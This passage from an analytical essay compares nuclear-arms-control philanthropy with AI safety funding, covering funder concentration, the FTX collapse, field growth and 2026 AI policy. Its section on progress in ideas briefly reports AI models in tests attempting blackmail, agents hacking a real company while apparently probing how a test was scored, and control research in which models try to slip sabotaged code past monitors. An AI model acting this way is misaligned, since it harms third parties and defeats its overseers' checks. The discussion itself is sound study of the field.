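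Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Independent's *The last US-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he promised to keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

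American experts disagreed about that offer at a Senate hearing two days before the deadline, as the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control* (2026) reported. Trump had already told reporters, "If it expires, it expires." Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, argued for accepting the offer because she thought the United States would be worse off facing a rapid Russian expansion while also preparing for China's. Charles Richard, a retired admiral who had commanded American nuclear forces, opposed an extension without inspections and wanted China in any new agreement.

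New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without limits on their long-range weapons for the first time in more than 50 years. Trump turned down Putin's offer and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Geo News, *Trump REJECTS Putin's proposal, calls for fresh nuclear framework*). The two governments agreed to restore contacts between their militaries and to seek new talks soon (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

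Those six months passed without a successor. The State Department had meanwhile merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and cut about 22 percent of the staff in that part of the department, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported that the Kremlin was still calling for urgent talks in October, and that France planned to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

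There was a little more movement in November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This would not count as an opening under the rule used above, because a general statement about risk is not a commitment to new limits. China was still resisting a three-way treaty that month on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In December it was still reasonable to ask the question in the title of the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

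The loss of New START is weak evidence for or against MacArthur's decision to leave. Defenders could say it proves the foundation right about the politics, and critics could say the treaty might have survived if MacArthur had not weakened the groups that defended it. But a foundation has to decide with what it knows at the time, and in 2020 nobody knew that Russia would invade Ukraine or that Trump would return to office. It also matters how likely the treaty's end would have been if MacArthur had stayed. Suppose the chance was 90 percent with MacArthur's money and 92 percent without it. The treaty would then very probably have expired either way, so its expiry would be almost no evidence about whether MacArthur should have left.

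Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Gottemoeller argued for another year of limits before the Senate, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made a similar case in the press. Putin had made a specific offer that Trump could have accepted, but Trump wanted a different agreement. More research fellows in Washington might have helped with the next treaty, but it is hard to see how they would have changed his mind about this one.

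The expiry is still useful for judging the experts' ideas, because everyone had known the date for five years. A researcher could find out what the main nuclear groups had proposed by 2025 to address Richard's two objections, China's growing arsenal and the missing inspections. The researcher could then ask the senators and officials who agreed with Richard whether they had seen those proposals and what they thought was wrong with them.

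## The same tests applied to AI safety

AI safety is research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their developers' control. Like the nuclear field, it grew largely on money from a few philanthropists. Since MacArthur's announcement, nuclear groups have competed for less money, while in 2026 the largest funder of AI safety complained mainly that it lacked the staff to do more.

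### Dependence on one funder

That funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a donation platform.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
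|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
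| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. The $409 million also includes $85 million from a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its own 2025 count as $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, which would make Coefficient's share 69 percent.

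The apparent fall in Coefficient's share to 54 percent in 2026 depends heavily on two other funders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and Longview had taken down the page with its $200 million target. If the foundation gave nothing and Longview only repeated its $60 million, Coefficient's share would be 68 percent.

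AI safety depends much more heavily on its largest funder than nuclear security did on MacArthur, which gave about a third of private nuclear funding. But AI safety would also have much more money left if its largest funder withdrew. Even on those cautious assumptions, the funders other than Coefficient would give about $460 million in 2026, eight to ten times what the whole nuclear field received in a year before MacArthur left.

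But counting funders hides how few people the money comes from. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which recommended $34 million in grants. The main round of 2026 recommended $63 million, of which Tallinn again supplied $34 million and Moskovitz the rest. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which donors share a panel of evaluators. If Moskovitz lost interest in AI, or lost his fortune, all three funders would shrink together.

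A grantee's list of donors can mislead in the same way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University center and the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient has also supported the Georgetown center. The AI Safety Fund received money from Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The five supporters therefore represent somewhat fewer than five independent decisions to fund FAR.AI.

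In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked others to correct its blind spots. Many of its main grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source. A group with such a limit can accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere, which Coefficient presents as a reason for other donors to give. It doesn't mention that losing a donor has the opposite effect. If a group funded equally by Good Ventures and other donors loses $1 million from a small donor, it also has to turn down $1 million from Good Ventures, so a donor much smaller than MacArthur could do a lot of damage by leaving.

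The grants have also become hard to replace. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. That is about $23 million a year for one organization, more than the about $17.5 million a year MacArthur had been giving the entire nuclear field.

MacArthur has since moved into AI. It runs an AI Opportunity program and belongs to Humanity AI, a group of foundations that has committed $500 million to a "people-centered" future for the technology. Manifund doesn't list MacArthur among AI safety funders, and MacArthur seems more interested in how AI affects ordinary life than in catastrophes. If so, its money will do little to reduce AI safety's dependence on Coefficient.

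### The Future Fund's collapse

AI safety has already lost one large funder almost overnight. FTX's Future Fund, whose failure also cost the nuclear field its expected new money, opened in February 2022 and made grants worth around $100 million before it closed that November, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available, and many early donors to AI safety came from it.)

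*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about $32 million of this went to AI safety. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organizations. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, an AI company, which leaves about $30 million for the others. Some recipients feared that the bankruptcy court would take back money they already had.

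Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to step in because its own capital had shrunk along with Meta's share price. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that it would pause most new commitments in AI, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism. The pause lasted until about the end of December, leaving applicants who had lost one funder unable to turn to the other.

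During the pause, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly every grant they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months by expected good per dollar, then set a new funding standard based on what they could afford each year. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that about 40 percent of the money had gone to grants that would have met the new standard outright, and about 70 percent to grants that would have met it under certain conditions. His best estimate was 55 percent. He added that the remaining 45 percent had not gone to bad grants, and that the standard had risen because there was less money for a growing number of projects.

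A project that was worth funding in October 2022 could therefore fall below the funding cutoff in January even though the project itself hadn't changed. MacArthur never published a similar ranking of its nuclear grants, so nobody outside the foundation can say which ones it would have kept on half the budget.

Smaller funders tightened at the same time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supported individuals and new projects, raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) calculates that the fund would have rejected 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants under the new standard. About 45 percent of the fund's 2022 money came from Open Philanthropy, so it was hardly an independent source of support. It tried to become more independent, but its recorded grants fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.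 Its outgoing managers partly blamed friction within their parent institution, so the closure may have had little to do with FTX.

Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 to help people who had lost Future Fund grants change careers or find other work. It also supported some of the affected organizations but recorded those grants elsewhere, so the total cost of the rescue is hard to work out.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, did badly. It lost two of its three largest funders, first FTX and later Good Ventures. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes the group's explanation that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, even though most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If that account is right, a donor overruled the people it paid to judge quality. Lightcone's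 head has since announced Moskovitz's interest in Lightcone Commons, so such a break may not be permanent.

The field as a whole kept growing. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, an increase of roughly 40 percent a year. This growth is limited evidence that a field can withstand losing a major funder, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and public interest in AI rose enormously. A funder larger than the Future Fund also remained. By 2023 its AI safety teams lacked staff more than money, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. When MacArthur left, the nuclear field had neither a surge in public interest nor a larger remaining funder.

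### People and organizations

The 1,100 workers include about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. The count comes from a list of known organizations, and readers pointed out some that it had missed, so the true number for 2025 is probably higher. The growth rate could be too high or too low. For example, an organization that existed in 2022 but was found only in the later search would be counted as growth.

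Funders mostly measure their success by counting people. Their favorite example is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It began as a student side project with a first cohort of five fellows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and says over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, discloses that his wife works at MATS.

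The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. Coefficient pays for MATS and also funds many of the organizations that might hire its alumni, so the figure partly reflects how much Coefficient spends on jobs. People who can pass such a selective process might also have entered the field anyway. The congressional fellowships that MacArthur paid for had the same problem, but MATS could solve it more easily because it rejects so many applicants. If 80 percent of those it admits end up in the field, and 60 percent of those it narrowly rejects do too, the program's contribution is closer to 20 percentage points.

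BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, had trained over 4,500 people by October 2025. It has also made 1,276 grants, nearly all in 2026, averaging about $7,200 each. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organizations, counts 30 launches and 200 career changes. These numbers can help donors decide where to give, but like N Square's count of fellows, they provide little evidence of the quality of the work.

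Coefficient calls the amount it gives "a proxy" for how many good opportunities it is finding. But Coefficient has also changed its procedures, which weakens the proxy. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. For example, Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Giving would have risen under these rules even if the applications had been no better, though faster decisions may well be worth some extra mistakes.

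People able to choose grants are scarcer than money. Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on its AI-focused teams, so each would have to direct about $23 million to give away $1 billion. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its team leaders wrote that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A commenter found this odd and named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that such groups might want money from other donors, which was scarcer, or might want to spend it on work that fell below Coefficient's standard. Others had received a grant too recently to be reconsidered, or were waiting because nobody had time to assess them.

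AI safety can have more money than it can spend while good groups are still short of funds. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* claims that most activities that would help have no significant project behind them, including policy work in many important countries. By the standards of the Strong Field Framework, the field has plenty of funding and a good supply of newcomers, but not enough experienced people to lead or judge the work.

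### Signs of progress in the ideas

Coefficient's staff concluded in early 2025 that technical research no longer lacked useful approaches and mainly needed money and people. They then raised technical funding from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A funder about to triple its spending has some incentive to think the ideas are ready, so its conclusion is worth checking against what researchers outside the funded groups have done with them.

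One of the better examples is *AI control*, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped pioneer. Control researchers ask whether a model's safeguards would still work if the model were trying to get around them. They can test this by having a model try to slip sabotaged code past a monitor and counting how often it succeeds. Other teams can repeat the test with a better attacker or a different monitor. The British government's AI Security Institute has taken up this work, so at least one outside institution has found it good enough to build on.

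Common tests have spread too. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks developed at Stanford, and for LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Evaluators now use both to check new models before release. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can at least look at the same score. The nuclear field has few tools like this, because researchers can't rerun an arms race under a different treaty and compare the results.

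The field has also made some successful predictions of the kind Lakatos valued. Researchers had argued for years that an AI system rewarded for reaching a measured goal might deceive people or break rules to reach it. By 2025, models in artificial tests had tried to blackmail their designers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a real company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which is close to what the researchers had predicted.

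A warning that AI systems may misbehave can hardly be wrong. A better prediction would have specified which kind of test would go wrong and how often. Berger wrote that people who expected rapid progress had been more accurate than he was, but they were right about how capable AI would become, which doesn't confirm their views about how dangerous it would be.

The field's ideas may also be less settled than its growth suggests. People in it disagree about what would help, and sometimes about whether a project would do good or harm. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while many technical groups try to make increasingly capable systems safe to use. In 2026 the staff who run the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. Nuclear experts are similarly split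 over deterrence, and neither field has found an experiment that would settle its disagreement.

AI safety results also go out of date. METR measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. It has struggled to keep measuring this because the newest models can do most of its tasks. A safeguard that held against last year's model may fail against the next one, so researchers have to redo a lot of work just to keep their knowledge current. In nuclear policy, by contrast, an analysis of how inspections fail can stay useful for decades.

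The agreement that does exist may partly come from having one main funder. When Coefficient tripled its technical funding, it published a list of research directions it wanted to support and made more than 200 grants over the year. Researchers would have moved towards those directions whether or not they were right. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that a smaller donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of that work. Having several funders therefore helps protect a field from bad ideas as well as from running out of money.

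On balance, the evidence of intellectual progress seems stronger for AI safety than for the nuclear field, because outsiders have adopted specific methods and can check them. Most of those methods measure or contain the models that exist now, but whether they would work on a system much more capable than its supervisors is still mostly a matter of argument.

### AI policy since early 2026

Coefficient's 2025 list of successes includes the two benchmarks, public data on AI, early research on computer security and several training programs, but no law. In MacArthur's theory of change, these successes are early steps, comparable to credible proposals and better informed officials. The later steps are rules and corporate behavior that make a catastrophe less likely, and both have often been in the news.

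No evaluator seems to have graded these events as palliative, stabilizing or transformative, so the grades below are an outsider's judgment from public information.

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. This power is stabilizing because a company can no longer drop its duties under the rules when they become inconvenient. The power would become transformative if the Commission used it to make a company change or withhold a dangerous model it would otherwise have released.

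Little evidence connects the EU's power to philanthropy. The Astralis Foundation funds the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, which could affect how the Commission uses its powers. But the EU adopted the law in 2024 after years of negotiation among governments, and general worry about technology companies might have been enough to pass it without philanthropy. Coefficient's predecessor was also an awkward source of money for European advocacy. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be influenced by an American funder, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*.

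Illinois has passed a law on auditing AI developers. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own safety rules, but someone else then has to act. The law is probably stabilizing if auditors get real access to the models and palliative if they mostly check paperwork. Funded groups may have more influence on how the law works than they had on its passage. An audit requirement will achieve little without competent auditors, and in spring 2026 Coefficient still listed specialized outside auditors among the projects it wanted someone to start. Coefficient claims no credit for the law in its September 2026 account of its AI work, but this is weak evidence against a connection because advocates often prefer not to advertise their influence.

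On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police." It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Its most likely grade is palliative, because it may slow the loss of good practice while companies compete, but any of them can stop complying. METR and Redwood had published reports on the Hugging Face attack a month earlier, and work by groups like these had already made outside auditing a familiar idea. But the attack would have alarmed officials even without the reports. Showing that the reports influenced the accord would require drafts of it or testimony from the people who wrote it.

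Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped that pledge, and under its revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change was a loss, so none of the three grades applies, because they all describe some degree of help.

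This case has one of the clearest links to an outside group. METR, under an earlier name, helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, and several companies adopted one. An evaluator could reasonably have called it a stabilizing success then. Anthropic kept the strict form of its policy for less than three years, and seems to have weakened it mainly because of competition. Grantees who kept European governments committed to the Iran agreement were in a similar position. They could affect what their side was willing to do, but not what its rivals did.

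Taken together, the events resemble MacArthur's results. The evidence of influence is strongest for technical tools and particular proposals, and it gets weaker as the events become more important. But AI policy is changing quickly, with several openings in a single year, compared with about one every five years in the nuclear record.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made its influence easier to trace by offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, which would look for problems such as systems escaping from a test environment. If such inspections begin, anyone can see whether they meet the prize's terms. The companies might have started them anyway, so this doesn't fully settle whether the prize caused them, but it is a much better test than asking grantees whether they were influential.

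### Money from AI companies and governments

If Coefficient left, AI companies and governments could replace some of its money, but the companies' joint effort has been small so far. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, an initiative of more than $10 million. That is under 3 percent of what Coefficient gave in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, now plans to spend what remains on narrow research projects, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

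Larger promises have followed. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The computing power would help a group that runs large experiments, but it can't pay a policy analyst's salary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies contribute to the British government's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. In the United States, two government agencies fund university research on interpreting and controlling AI, with awards of about $1.5 million each.

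The AI companies' most important contribution may be employing safety researchers. MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies. A researcher whose nonprofit closed could often continue similar work at a company, probably for much more money. Nuclear experts who lost MacArthur's support had few comparable employers. Even if every foundation funding AI safety closed, a good deal of technical research would continue.

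But it would continue under the direction of companies that want to sell AI, and they would have less reason to pay for research that might delay a product. Some work would hardly survive. A company is unlikely to fund a campaign for stricter laws against itself, or to keep paying an auditor who often recommends against release. Even an honest auditor that depends on the company for 40 percent of its income might soften a finding if it is worried about next year's payroll.

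Philanthropic money can have this problem too. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so successful pressure to delay OpenAI's models could leave the foundation with less money for grants. Some funders have adopted rules against such conflicts. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that when it backs for-profit AI companies, it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend.

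Donors who got rich from AI could also all lose money at once. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. If AI shares fell sharply, those donations, the AI companies' own grants and some of their research jobs might shrink together, much as the Future Fund failed while Meta's shares were down. Having many donors therefore protects the field less than it seems to when their wealth depends on the same industry.

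### Where the comparison breaks down

Published comparisons of nuclear security and AI safety tend to focus on where the next dollar does more good. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* explains that Open Philanthropy did not treat nuclear security as one of its main causes because it was, on average, less cost-effective than AI work. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of which field is more mature, since donations can do a lot of good in a neglected field with weak organizations, while a strong field may have no use for more money.

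The biggest difference between the fields is how quickly people can learn that they are wrong. People may not learn whether an arms control proposal works until two governments want a treaty. A researcher can test a safeguard on an AI model this month and try another next month. In the earlier probability example, a field with a 30 percent chance of an opening each year had to fail for nine years before an observer could be 95 percent sure it had stalled. If researchers had an equally informative trial every three months, nine failures would take a little over two years.

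This advantage applies to only part of AI safety. Persuading governments to regulate AI is slow and political, like nuclear diplomacy. A method that passes a technical test may also fail to prevent a disaster, and researchers could spend years improving scores on tests that turn out to be irrelevant. Still, a funder of technical work has less excuse than MacArthur had for not knowing whether its grantees' methods work as claimed.

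The time available may also be much shorter. Coefficient thinks AI that transforms society might arrive within a few years, and one of its teams plans for that possibility while others allow for a later date. If the short estimate is right, a review after five years, like MacArthur's, could come too late. Patience would also be harder to justify. Foundations that supported nuclear experts through the 1980s could wait for a success like Nunn-Lugar, but a similar opening for AI experts in 2040 will not help if the important decisions are made in 2028.

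A short deadline is therefore a good reason to give money quickly and accept more failures. But a funder with poor results can also use it as an excuse, by saying there is no time to check. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* wrote that Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight," and asked for a public account of what went wrong. Others may judge the grant more kindly, but an account would take a few people a few weeks, so even a funder in a hurry could complete one before giving away another billion dollars.
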